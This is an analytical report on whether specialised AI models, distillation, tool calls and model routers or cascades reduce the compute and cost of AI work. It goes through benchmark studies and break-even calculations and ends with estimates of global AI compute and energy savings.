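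"Competitive" is a loose word, and the same survey lists tasks on which large models are still better, including questions that need a lot of stored knowledge the model can't look up, code repair across large projects, and judgements on data unlike the training data. This makes sense if a student model can copy its teacher's methods more easily than it can store all the teacher's knowledge. Student models may also copy the teacher's long outputs. The slimmed-down R1 in the AI Energy Score tests used about 150 times as much energy with reasoning on as with it off, which could easily outweigh a fivefold saving per token.

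Distillation requires a teacher model that has already been trained. Suppose a teacher with 50 billion active parameters writes a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, and an 8-billion-parameter student trains on them once. Writing the answers takes 10²⁰ FLOP, and training the student takes about half as much. If the teacher was pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, that took 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 30,000 times as much as the whole distillation. Distillation can therefore pass on an existing ability with relatively little compute, but it does much less to reduce the compute needed to create that ability.

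It also helps specialists, such as Strassenburg and colleagues' classifiers, which learned from a large model's labels. Sharma and Mehta recommend a similar approach for software agents: collect 10,000 to 50,000 records of successful work, sort them by type of task, and train a small add-on to a shared model for each type. If a better teacher can produce a better small general-purpose model, it can usually produce better specialists too.

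### Reasoning effort

Large 4's low, medium and high reasoning settings change how many tokens the model writes, and therefore the total cost, but not the compute per token. At Mistral's prices of $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, processing a million film reviews like those in the worked example would cost about $107 with direct answers and about $2,200 with 1,000 reasoning tokens per review.

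Whether the extra text is worth generating depends on the question. *R2-ROUTER* (Xue, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 open models, with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, to answer questions from six benchmarks within a series of length limits, such as 10, 50 or 500 tokens. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades correlated at 0.82 with those of human annotators on a sample of 500.

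With these data, Xue and colleagues could describe each model by a curve of quality against cost, instead of the single point used in earlier work. A large model that looked too expensive at its usual answer length could sometimes, when limited to a short answer, give a better one than a small model for the same money. A system that chose both the model and the answer length matched the quality of earlier systems, which chose only the model, at a quarter to a fifth of the cost.

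In a comparison of three of the models, quality peaked at 0.98 when answers were chosen with perfect hindsight, compared with 0.90 when each model had only one answer per question. Part of that improvement may be luck, since picking the best of many attempts gives better results than a single attempt even if the length makes no difference. The fourfold to fivefold saving is better evidence, because the system had to choose before it saw any answers.

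Index costs from Tom's Hardware also suggest that a general-purpose model's size is a poor guide to what it costs to use. MiMo-V2.6-Pro and GLM-5.3 have nearly the same active parameter count and score, but GLM-5.3 at its maximum setting costs 15 times as much per task. Prices per token may explain some of the difference. The Large 4 preview was expensive because it wrote 200 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 81 million for the median model.

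Mistral then trained the model for three more weeks before releasing the weights. By the company's own figures, the finished version scores 48% on a coding index, one point below GLM-5.3, and uses 47% fewer tokens per task. If the token comparison is also with GLM-5.3, Large 4 would use about 30% less compute per task for nearly the same score, even though it uses 30% more per token.

Turning reasoning off still leaves the 690-fold gap for film reviews, because the model has to process each review with all of its active parameters.

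### Tool calls

A general-purpose model can also leave part of the work to a program. It receives a description of the available tools and writes a short call in a fixed format. Other software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's text, and the model uses the result to write its answer.

Suppose a user asks a model with 50 billion active parameters to multiply two eight-digit numbers, and the model uses a calculator. It reads 150 tokens of question and tool description, writes a 30-token call, reads a 10-token result and writes a 20-token answer. These 210 tokens take 2.1 × 10¹³ FLOP. Working out the product in 1,000 reasoning tokens would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the calculator saves four-fifths of the compute, and the answer will be right if the model copied the numbers correctly. The multiplication itself takes only a few operations, so almost all the remaining compute goes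 to reading the request, calling the calculator and reporting the result.

When the tool itself uses more compute, the number of calls matters more. Suppose a chess engine spends 10¹⁰ operations on each move. A model that makes a 210-token call for every move uses about 2,000 times as much compute as the engine. If it makes one call to have the engine play a whole 40-move game, the ratio falls to about 50.

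The film reviews are an extreme case. If the general-purpose model called a classifier separately for each review, it would have to read the review and copy it into the call, which would take more compute than judging the review directly. A single call that runs the classifier on a file of a million reviews would add only about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per review, a thousandth of what the classifier uses. That would close the gap, but only because the specialist would be doing the work, and somebody would have to train it first.

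A smaller model may be able to write tool calls. Sharma and Mehta argue that success with tools depends more on correct arguments and a strict format than on the number of parameters. The software that runs the model can enforce the format by blocking any token that would break it. They claim that models with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters make common calls 10 to 30 times more cheaply than large ones, but their evidence is thin. In the table that compares set-ups, they give "representative" values and tell readers to fill in their own measurements. They also count a task as successful if the call has a valid format and runs without error, and a call can meet both conditions even when the model has chosen the wrong tool.

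### Chips built for particular models

Most AI chips can run many kinds of network, and this flexibility takes up circuitry and power. One modest way for designers to give some of it up is to support a compact number format. The 4-bit version of Large 4, which news.at reports is for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, takes up about 40% less memory than the 8-bit version. A more specialised chip could run only transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models.

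At the extreme, a manufacturer could build the weights of one trained model into a chip's circuits, so the chip never has to fetch them from memory. This could save much of the time and energy a model spends writing text token by token. Makers' figures for such chips need independent checks, because the maker chooses which model to run and how busy to keep the chip. A fixed chip also becomes useless when the model needs an update, and a trillion parameters would need an enormous amount of circuitry. The design better suits a small model that does the same job for years, so it could widen the gap on narrow tasks.

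### What remains for narrow and for varied work

When a firm sends the same instructions with every review, the service can store the processed instructions and reuse them. Mistral charges a tenth of the normal price for stored input. If reusing stored tokens took no compute, the general-purpose model would process 101 new tokens per review and the classifier 100, so nearly all of the remaining gap would be due to model size. The last column below shows how many reviews it takes before the classifier has saved as much compute as its fine-tuning used, assuming four passes over 25,000 labelled reviews.

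| General-purpose model | Compute relative to the classifier | Reviews needed to repay the fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4, 52 billion active | about 480 | about 630 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, 18 billion active | about 165 | about 1,800 |
| A distilled model, 8 billion | about 73 | about 4,100 |

These figures assume that the labels already exist. If the general-purpose model has to write them, that takes another 25,000 requests, and the classifier must save that much more compute before it reduces the total. A firm with a million reviews a month would still reach that point in about a day. After that, the classifier uses at least 98% less compute per review than any of the three models. The gap in price is smaller. Using the token counts that Valdes Gonzalez recorded for Claude, Large 4 would cost about $267 per million reviews, compared with $12 for DistilBERT.

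A council that sorts 500 letters once, by a rule it will never reuse, has no labelled examples to start from, and its volume is below every figure in the last column. The same is true of someone who asks an assistant for something different every time. For this kind of work, the general-purpose model is already cheaper, and most of the possible savings come from choosing a less expensive one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna got the same index score as the Large 4 preview, and Tom's Hardware puts Luna's cost at $0.07 per task, compared with $1.13 for the preview.

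## How much does routing tasks to cheaper models save?

Most firms have some requests that are routine enough for a cheap specialised model and others that need a strong general-purpose one. A firm can use both by adding a router, a component that decides which model handles each request. The saving depends less on the specialised model's price than on how much of the firm's bill comes from requests that model can handle, and on how well the router tells easy requests from hard ones.

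### Predicting the right model, or trying a cheap one first

A predictive router chooses before any model has answered. A small network turns the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for requests with similar meanings. From the embedding, the router estimates how likely each available model is to give a good answer. It then picks the model with the highest value of

estimated quality − *λ* × cost

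where *λ* sets how much quality the operator will give up to save money. Suppose a strong model costs 1 per request, a cheap one costs 0.05, and *λ* is 0.1. If the router gives the strong model a 95% chance of a good answer and the cheap one 90%, the values are 0.85 and 0.895, so the cheap model gets the request. If the cheap model's chance is only 60%, its value falls to 0.595 and the strong model gets the request.

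The operator gets these estimates by running the candidate models on a sample of past requests, grading the answers and fitting the router to the results.

Some routers use a simpler rule and call the strong model whenever the cheap model's estimated quality falls below a fixed threshold. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) shows how this can waste money. With a threshold of 0.80, the router pays for the strong model when it would raise quality from 0.79 to 0.80, but not when it would raise quality from 0.81 to 1.00.

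A cascade doesn't predict anything in advance. The cheap model answers every request, and a checker then accepts the answer or passes the request to a stronger model. If the cheap model costs *c*, the checker *k* and the strong model 1, and the checker accepts a share *a* of the answers, the average cost is

*c* + *k* + (1 − *a*)

This is less than 1 only if *a* is greater than *c* + *k*. If the cheap model costs 0.05 and the checker costs 0.01, the cascade saves money when the checker accepts more than 6% of answers.

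A good checker can also raise quality. If two models are each right half the time, independently of one another, dividing requests between them at random still gets only half right. A cascade with a perfect checker gets 75% right, because the second model tries every request the first one got wrong. Perfect checkers are rare, though. Software can run generated code against tests, but it can't easily check whether business advice is sound. In one of Elbakoury and colleagues' tests, a checker accepted any answer with a confidence score of 90 or more, and 81% of the answers it accepted were wrong. A plain program that compared answers with the source text accepted only 27% of them, but all of those were right.

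FrugalGPT, a cascade that Chen, Zaharia and Zou introduced in 2023, used a DistilBERT model to score each answer. According to Elbakoury and colleagues, its headline claim was that it cut costs by up to 98% while matching the accuracy of the best single model, and in a detailed case study it matched GPT-4 at a fifth of the cost. RouteLLM, which Ong and colleagues released in 2024, is a predictive router trained on human preferences between models' answers. Choosing between GPT-4 and the cheaper Mixtral 8x7B, it cut costs by a factor of 3.7 on a test of conversation and 1.5 on school mathematics. These savings came with some loss of quality, as RouteLLM kept about 95% of GPT-4's score on the conversation test and 87% on the mathematics.

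### How the saving adds up

Many practical systems combine the two designs: a router sends some requests to a specialist, and the strong model redoes the ones that fail. Let the strong model cost 1 per request, the specialist 0.05 and the router 0.01. The router sends 60% of requests to the specialist, and 5% of those need a rerun. The average cost per request is

0.01 + 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.47

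The four terms are the router, the specialist, the requests that go straight to the strong model, and the reruns. The firm saves 53%, assuming it can spot the failed answers for free. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Average cost |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Specialist ten times cheaper | 0.443 |
| Specialist free | 0.44 |
| 20% of the specialist's requests need a rerun | 0.56 |
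| Specialist takes 80% of requests | 0.29 |

A specialist that used no compute would lower the total by only 0.03, because the other 40% of requests would still use as much compute as before. Even if the router also used none and there were no reruns, the total could not fall below 0.40. Large savings on single tasks therefore have a limited effect on the total. The small classifier in the film-review example used about 1/690 of the general-purpose model's compute, but replacing 0.05 with that figure in the formula lowers the total only to 0.44.

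Routing can save no more than the rerouted requests would have cost on the strong model, and their share of the cost can be much smaller than their share of the calls. Suppose a firm sends 60% of its requests to a specialist model, but these are short and would each cost only 0.3 times as much as the average request on the strong model. Together they make up 18% of the original bill. If the specialist costs a twentieth as much as the strong model on the same request, the firm saves about 17%.

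Elbakoury and colleagues give a more extreme case. If a strong model costs 25 times as much per token as a cheap one and handles 2% of requests, routing appears to cut costs by a factor of 16.9. But if those 2% use 100 times as many tokens each as the other requests, the actual factor is 1.46. Hard requests probably tend to use more tokens, especially when the model has to reason or work through many steps, so a report that a router "avoids 90% of calls to the strong model" is a poor guide to how much money it saves.

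The tenfold saving in the paper's title comes from a worked example with invented prices. In the example, two million requests a month would cost $30,000 on a frontier model. A small model is assumed to be able to answer 90% of them, a medium one 8% and the frontier model the rest. A predictive router cuts the bill to $2,772. A cascade cuts it to $3,066, but only if checking each answer costs almost nothing. If a medium-sized language model has to check the answers, the cascade costs $16,200 and the saving falls to a factor of 1.9.

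The example also assumes that the router can tell which 90% of requests the cheap model can handle. Suppose a cheap model gets 90% of requests right, a strong one gets 99% right, and the firm wants 98%. If the router can't tell the requests apart, it can only send a random share of them to the strong model. That share has to be about 89% to meet the firm's target, so the saving is only about 11%.

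### What a perfect router could save

Researchers often measure the potential of routing with an oracle router, an imaginary router that always makes the best choice because it has access to the results. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) calculate how much it would save for 21 models on 16 benchmarks, which include programming, medical calculation, reasoning and work at a computer's command line. Nearly all of the team work at Martian, a company that develops model routing. Each model answered every question ten times, and the costs are list prices from January 2026.

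The oracle router matched the accuracy of the best single model on each benchmark while saving 85% on average. The saving ranged from 59% on multi-step programming tasks to 99.5% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the cost fell from $2.61 to $0.25 per task. When used to improve accuracy instead of saving money, the oracle router made 54% fewer errors than the best single model.

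These numbers would have been higher without a correction for luck. If two models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, one may get seven out of ten attempts right and the other four. A simple oracle, which picks whichever model scored higher, would credit the first with 70% accuracy even though its true chance is 50%. Fowler and colleagues found that this effect inflated accuracy by up to 8.7%, and used statistical models to remove it. The 82% in the paper's subtitle is a separate result. It is the reduction in errors if a perfect judge picked the best of many answers at no cost.

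The 85% figure is an upper limit for these models and prices, because the oracle chooses a model using graded answers to the question it is routing. A real router has only the question, which may not be enough to predict some differences between models. Fowler and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the gaps "achievable today with existing models".

### What real routers have saved

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of working routers. It contains graded answers from 33 models on 21 datasets, over 400,000 according to the abstract or about 391,000 according to the paper's own statistics. One part tests whether routing among 20 small models of roughly equal size improves accuracy. The other measures both accuracy and cost when routing among 13 leading models with very different prices, including GPT-5. Li and colleagues ran ten routing methods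 on these data.

In the test with prices, the best router cut costs by 31.7% while matching GPT-5's accuracy, and a router set for quality alone scored up to 4% higher than GPT-5. Several routers did neither, so sending everything to GPT-5 was better than using them. Reimplementations of FrugalGPT and Hybrid LLM, another early system, struggled to save money without losing accuracy.

Among the small models, the leading methods scored almost the same. One of them, Avengers, needs no neural-network training. It sorts past questions into clusters and uses the models that did best in each. The leading methods all scored about as well as a rule that assigns one fixed model to each dataset, which suggests that they mostly learn to recognise a question's subject, such as mathematics or programming, rather than its difficulty. On questions that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly, two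 leading routers picked a correct model less than a quarter of the time, compared with at most 15% for a random choice. Some of those rare correct answers may have been lucky guesses, which no router could predict.

Routers worked about as well with an embedding model of 23 million parameters as with one of 7 billion. For a 300-token request, the smaller one needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of what a model with 50 billion active parameters needs just to process the input. The formula's allowance of 0.01 for the router is therefore more than enough.

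Some commercial products also include routers. Li and colleagues mention OpenAI's GPT-5, which launched with real-time routing, and Hugging Face's HuggingChat Omni, but the only commercial router they tested was from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Its accuracy was 24.7% below GPT-5's. OpenRouter chooses from its own list of models, which customers could not change, so the poor result may be due to the list as much as to the router. A test of one router is also weak evidence for the abstract's statement about "commercial routers".

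One reason for small savings is that many routers call the strongest model when they don't need to. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) gradually raised the limit on what several routers could spend per request. On RouterBench, an older set of answers from 11 models, some routers eventually sent almost every request to GPT-4. An oracle router that breaks ties in favour of the cheaper model used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of requests. At least two models with different prices tied on 95% of the RouterBench requests.

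The cause seems to be that a router's estimates for individual requests carry over a model's average performance. Suppose a cheap model and GPT-4 would both answer an easy question correctly. The router may still score GPT-4 at 0.92 and the cheap model at 0.90 because GPT-4 is better on average, and it picks GPT-4 every time because of this tiny difference. Lai and colleagues tested this explanation by splitting each router's score into the model's average over all requests and the part that varies with the request. When both models were equally good, a regression-based router chose the expensive one 97.6% of the time. It did so 98.6% of the time using only the averages, and about half the time using only the varying part.

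EquiRouter, the paper's own router, learns to rank models by quality and to choose the cheaper one in a tie. It saved more than any competing router while matching the strongest model's quality, but removing the preference for cheaper models reduced the saving by only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. The paper's diagnosis may be right, but most of EquiRouter's advantage must come from other parts of its design.

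Another cost comes before the router handles its first request, because the operator has to pay for the sample answers used to train it. Lai, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Should Pay for Itself*, calculate how many requests it takes to earn this back:

break-even point = cost of collecting the answers ÷ saving per request

The paper's router, SaveRouter, reduces the first number by buying only 33–41% of the possible answers, chosen to be as informative as possible. The table compares its results with EquiRouter's. The savings are relative to always using the best single model, at the same average quality.

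| Benchmark | SaveRouter's saving | Requests to break even | EquiRouter's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMRouterBench | 77% | 5,300 | not tested |
| RouterBench | 32% | 42,600 | 11% |
| MMR-Bench (text and images) | 22% | 18,200 | 12% |
| MixInstruct | 6% | 1.23 million | 5% |
| RouterEval | not tested | not tested | 22% |

By the paper's figures, collecting the answers for MixInstruct cost as much as about 79,000 requests to the best single model. SaveRouter then saved 6.4% of that model's cost on each request, so a firm with a million requests would have spent less without it. The fastest conventional router needed 11.6 million requests to break even. These figures exclude the cost of training the routers.

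The 77% saving is far above anything else in the table, and more than twice the best saving that Li and colleagues found on their own benchmark. It probably overstates what a firm could expect. SaveRouter was trained on a fifth of the questions and tested on the rest, so every test question came from a dataset that had also supplied training questions, whereas real requests do not come from a fixed set of datasets. Where the data came with task labels, SaveRouter also used them to group the training questions. Without the labels, its saving on LLMRouterBench fell to 68%.

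Results also vary by benchmark. Avengers-Pro, a version of Avengers that takes cost into account, was nearly unbeatable on LLMRouterBench. But in tests by Lai and colleagues on RouterBench, Avengers-Pro and four of the other six existing routers in the same group never reached the strongest model's quality at any price.

All of these studies also reuse stored answers, and they report the cheapest setting at which a router reached the target. A firm has to choose the setting before it sees the results, so it may choose a worse one.

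Elbakoury and colleagues tested a cascade with live calls and included every call in its cost. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, answered 1,319 school mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset. A separate call to Luna rated its confidence in each answer, and doubtful cases went to the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. The cascade got 97.95% right, one question more than Sol alone (97.88%). Sol alone cost 2.19 times as much, so the cascade saved 54%. Leaving out the cost of the confidence ratings would have raised the factor to 2.70.

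That is a good result, but it is far from tenfold, and it comes from an easy test on which both models are strong. When the researchers trained a predictive router on the same kind of question and tested it on 2,500 new ones, it did no better than randomly splitting the questions between the two models at the same cost. This fits the idea that routers mainly recognise subjects, since GSM8K covers only one. A cascade can still work there because its checker uses the answer as well as the question.

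Equal average quality can also hide serious failures on particular types of question. In an example from the same paper, a cheap model is right 99% of the time, but all its errors are on one type of question about drug interactions. A firm that accepts 99% of the frontier model's quality could send everything to the cheap model, and every patient with that question would get a wrong answer. Some operators therefore always send medical, legal or financial requests to the strongest model, which again reduces the share of spending that can move to a cheaper one.

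### Specialists inside software agents

Most of the cheap models in these tests are smaller general-purpose models, not specialists. The case for routing work to specialists is stronger in agents, which are programs that use a language model and other software to carry out a task in many steps. An agent makes many narrow requests in a fixed format, such as turning a user's sentence into a search command, and its code already specifies the type of each request. A developer can therefore assign a model to each type in advance and may not need a learned router.

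*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from researchers at the chip maker Nvidia, argues that small models should handle most of these requests. It counts a model as small if it runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters. Much like Sharma and Mehta, the researchers recommend sorting an agent's recorded requests by task and fine-tuning a small model on each group.

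For three open-source agents, they estimated how many of the calls to a large model a suitable specialised model could handle instead.

| Agent | What it does | Replaceable calls |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company, with roles such as architect and engineer | 60% |
| Open Operator | Automates workflows | 40% |
| Cradle | Operates computer programs through screenshots and simulated input | 70% |

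The researchers estimated these shares from reading about the agents' tasks and did not test them by replacing any calls. The estimates are also shares of calls, not of cost. In the worked formula, replacing 60% of requests, the share estimated for MetaGPT, saved 53% if all requests cost the same and 15% if the replaceable ones were short. The lower figure may be closer, because the calls left to a large model, such as planning a program's architecture or finding a bug, are likely to be the long ones.

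The paper states that its views are the researchers' own, but its list of capable small models includes two Nvidia families, and it cites Nvidia software as a reason to expect cheaper serving. The 10-to-30-fold gap in serving costs quoted earlier also comes from this paper, which takes it from a survey and three online articles, not its own measurements.

It answers three objections. One is that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. The researchers reply that scaling studies usually keep the model's design fixed and ignore fine-tuning, and that agents split complex problems into steps simple enough for a small model. They add that a small model is cheap enough to run that it can reason for longer. The point about fine-tuning is the strongest, and the classification results described earlier support it. Longer reasoning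 is a weaker reply, because the extra tokens use up the saving. Some model also has to split the problem into steps, which is one of the harder jobs.

Another objection is that large models remain cheaper in practice because a central service can keep its machines busy, while a specialised model with few requests sits idle. The researchers call this view valid and say that which is cheaper depends on the case. They expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to favour small models.

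The last objection is that agents built on large models are just as possible a future, and that large models have a head start. The researchers concede this too. They cite an estimated $57 billion of investment in central cloud infrastructure, and don't say when they expect developers to switch.

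## Would the total compute used for AI fall?

It would probably fall by much less than the savings on single tasks suggest, and it might not fall at all. Specialists and routers reduce the compute that goes into answering requests, but AI companies also use a great deal of compute for research and training. The total is

total = experiments + final training runs + general-purpose inference + specialists

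where the last term covers building, running and updating every specialist. Moving a task to a specialist lowers general-purpose inference, raises the specialists term and leaves the other two as they were.

### How AI companies divide their compute

Some of the best public estimates come from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its estimate for Anthropic in 2025 uses figures from The Information: $4.1 billion for training models, which Epoch treats as all of the company's research and development (R&D) compute, and a 40% gross margin on revenue of $4.5 billion. That margin implies that serving customers cost about $2.7 billion, so inference made up about 40% of Anthropic's compute spending and R&D about 60%.

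Most R&D compute goes on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas, and models that are never released, rather than on the models that companies release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) support this with new evidence from the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI earlier found the same pattern at OpenAI in 2024. Generating synthetic data also means running a model, so specialised models could save a little compute here. But experiments on a new general-purpose model still need that model.

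If half of Anthropic's inference moved to specialised systems that needed a tenth as much compute, its inference compute would fall by 45%, but its total compute by only 18%. If the 32% saving of the best router in LLMRouterBench applied to all of Anthropic's inference, total compute would fall by about 13%.

The 40% share for inference is rough. Serving customers can involve costs other than chips, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also host the developers' models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for that capacity, whereas OpenAI did not before 2026. Epoch's estimates follow each company's treatment, so the two companies' inference shares are hard to compare.

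Inference's share of the total may also grow. Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success, helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer outputs, which take more compute to generate. He estimates that it takes about 10,000 times as much of this training to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. If he is right, more of the total will go to inference, and specialists could affect a larger part of it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast and that the data on reinforcement learning are limited.

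The leading developers also account for only part of the world's AI compute. Clawdbytes (2026), summarising another Epoch analysis, reports that OpenAI probably used 10–15% of the total at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Some of the rest runs smaller companies' language models, and some runs recommendation systems, biology models and other AI that is already specialised. If the five developers used 40% of the world's AI compute and each cut its own use by 18%, the world total would fall by about 7%. Savings at other companies that run general-purpose models could make the fall larger.

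### The compute for building and maintaining specialists

Small classifiers take very little compute to build. The compute used to pre-train the teacher in the distillation example would be enough to fine-tune nearly 700 million film-review classifiers.

Specialists that write text need far more compute. Training only about 30,000 of the 8-billion-parameter students in that example would use as much as the pre-training run, including the compute the teacher uses to write answers for them. If developers trained each student ten times to find good settings, and repeated the whole process every month because the task kept changing, about 650 students would use as much compute in a year as the pre-training run. Each student would have to take over about 7 million requests of 1,000 tokens a month from the general-purpose model before it saved any compute.

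Checking a specialised system's output can also take more compute than producing it. If the general-purpose model in the film-review example rechecks 1% of the classifier's results, the checks use about seven times as much compute as the classifier. The overall saving then falls from 690-fold to 87-fold.

### When a specialist pays for itself

Firms usually decide on the basis of money, and money gives a much higher break-even point than compute. Suppose a specialist costs $50,000 to build, mostly for staff time, and $0.0001 per call, while a general-purpose model costs $0.002 per call. These are invented figures. The specialist pays for itself after

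$50,000 ÷ ($0.002 − $0.0001) ≈ 26 million calls

The film-review classifier, by contrast, saved as much compute as its fine-tuning had used within several hundred reviews. A firm with 100,000 requests a month could start saving compute on the first day, but would need 22 years to recover its $50,000. Such a firm will sensibly stay with the general-purpose model, so many specialised models that would save compute will never be built.

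The price of general-purpose models is also falling quickly, by 13x a year according to findings Epoch AI published in September 2026. *The Plunging Price of Thought*, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the report identifies the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date, counting the number of tokens used as well as the price per token. OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question.

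Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* puts the average fall at 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The fall is 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new and 32% two years later. The slower rate, about 4.7-fold a year, is probably a better guide for routine work such as sorting reviews, which general-purpose models have been able to do for years.

The table shows what one year of falling prices could do to the break-even point.

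| Change over the year | General-purpose price per call | Specialist price per call | Cost to build | Calls to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.002 | $0.0001 | $50,000 | 26 million |
| General-purpose price falls 4.7-fold | $0.00043 | $0.0001 | $50,000 | 150 million |
| General-purpose price falls 13-fold | $0.00015 | $0.0001 | $50,000 | 930 million |
| Both prices fall 13-fold | $0.00015 | $0.000008 | $50,000 | 340 million |
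| Both prices and the building cost fall 13-fold | $0.00015 | $0.000008 | $3,800 | 26 million |

The 930 million figure is pessimistic because it is based on a constant price for the specialist, and cheaper chips and better small models lower that price too. But even if both prices fall equally fast, the break-even point rises 13-fold, because each call saves less towards the $50,000 building cost. To prevent that, the building cost has to fall too, which depends largely on how much of the work people still do by hand.

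A firm that builds the specialist today and makes 5 million calls a month would recover what it spent in just over five months if prices stayed constant. If the general-purpose price instead fell steadily at 13-fold a year and the specialist's did not, the firm would have saved only about $37,000 after 14 months. By then the general-purpose model would cost less per call than the specialist, so the firm would never recover the rest. It would need at least 6.7 million calls a month to break even.

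Upkeep further increases the number of calls a specialised system needs to break even. If monitoring and updates cost $2,000 a month, covering them takes just over a million calls a month at today's prices, and about 37 million once the general-purpose price has fallen 13-fold.

The decline for any one firm is probably slower than Epoch's figure, which applies to a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. Epoch also warns that developers may train models for the benchmarks, so models with equal scores may not be equally useful. The rate also varies widely between tests. An earlier Epoch analysis found declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

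### Why a falling price is not falling compute

Part of the fall in price comes from using less computation, since smaller models can now reach scores that once required large ones. But some of it may come from shrinking profit margins. Emberson and Roodman suggest, but don't test, that the first company to reach a new level of performance can charge extra until competitors catch up.

Chips also become cheaper to buy and run, and AI companies learn to keep them busier. The programmer Willison (2026) noted on his blog that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July 2026. OpenAI credited better load balancing and more efficient code, which reduced idle time on its chips and some unnecessary work. Luna's number of active parameters presumably stayed the same, so its compute per request probably fell by much less than 80%.

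*The Price of Progress* (2025) describes one way to estimate how much less computation a given problem needs. It divides the price trend for open-weight models, which many companies compete to serve, by the fall in hardware prices.

Costs fall more slowly when the size of the model is fixed. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, reports that the research firm Gartner expects the cost of running a trillion-parameter model to fall by over 90% between 2025 and 2030, which is about 1.6-fold a year for a 90% fall. If that is roughly right, most of a 13-fold annual decline must come from smaller models, shorter answers and thinner margins, and only the first two reduce the number of operations.

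### Idle hardware

A count of operations leaves out idle chips, which someone still has to build and power. Suppose 1,000 specialists each have their own chip and are busy 2% of the time. Together they do as much work as 20 fully busy chips. A shared general-purpose model might need ten times as much compute for the same requests, equal to 200 fully busy chips. If it kept its chips busy half the time, it would need 400. The specialists would perform a tenth of the operations but need two and a half times as many chips.

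If the specialists could share machines and keep them equally busy, they would need only 40 chips. One machine can run many small models, or many of the add-ons to a shared model that Sharma and Mehta recommend. Sharing is practical for a large cloud company with thousands of customers, but less practical for a single firm whose specialist has to respond immediately to a few requests an hour.

### An estimate for the whole world

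da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues (2025), in *Small is Sufficient*, estimated how much energy the world could save if people stopped using unnecessarily large models. They covered 14 tasks, including translation, image classification and writing code. Most were the most popular tasks on Hugging Face, which together account for about 97% of the site's downloads.

For each task, they picked the model with the best score on public benchmarks and a second, efficient model. The efficient model had the highest ratio of score to parameters among models that scored less than 5% below the best. On four tasks no model met this condition, so they accepted a larger drop in score, up to 18.2%.

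They measured the energy use of these models on one server where they could, and estimated it for other models from a fitted formula:

log₁₀(energy) = *α* × log₁₀(parameters) + *β*

The median value of *α* was 0.59, so a model with ten times as many parameters used about four times as much energy. On a busy commercial service, energy use should be closer to proportional to model size, for the reasons given earlier, so the same switch could save more.

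Switching from the best model to the efficient one cut energy use by 65.8% on average and performance by 3.9%. Many people already use small models, so the saving was only 27.8% when da Silva Barros and colleagues switched just the users of models larger than the efficient one. The saving ranged from 1% to 98% by task and exceeded 80% for speech recognition and time-series forecasting, where popular models tend to be much larger than necessary. Average performance rose by 4%, because some widely used models are both larger and worse than the efficient ones. If everyone used the best model, energy use would rise by 111%.

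Applied to a projection for the world's data centres, the 27.8% saving comes to 31.9 terawatt-hours in 2025, about the annual output of five nuclear reactors. The researchers expect the saving to reach 106 terawatt-hours in 2028.

Their abstract calls the 27.8% a reduction in "AI energy consumption", but the calculation covers only inference. They put inference at 60% of AI's energy use, so the total saving would be about 17%. If inference's share were 40%, as Epoch's figures imply for Anthropic's spending, the total saving would be about 11%.

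The method is weaker in how it measures use. Nobody publishes how often people run each model, so da Silva Barros and colleagues used monthly downloads from Hugging Face and, for closed models, visits to websites. Downloads may not track use, because an automated test may download the same model every night, while a company that serves millions of customers may download it once. Visits to ChatGPT's website aren't comparable with downloads, and they miss requests that come from other companies' software.

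The average also weights each task by its downloads, although tasks differ greatly in energy use. Suppose text classification has 90 downloads that each lead to 1 unit of energy use, and text generation has 10 that each lead to 100 units. If switching saves 80% on classification and 10% on generation, the average weighted by downloads is 73%, but the actual saving is 16%. If the two percentages are swapped, the average is 17% and the actual saving is 74%. The 27.8% could therefore be far too high or far too low.

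The study selects smaller models whether or not they are specialised, so it also doesn't estimate what specialisation would save. For text generation, it switches from the 73-billion-parameter Qwen2 to an 8-billion-parameter InternLM model, and both are general-purpose. The largest savings come from speech recognition and time-series forecasting, where it replaces large specialists with small ones. Estimating the savings from specialisation would require data on how many requests to general-purpose models are narrow enough for specialists to handle, and a calculation of the compute saved by moving them.

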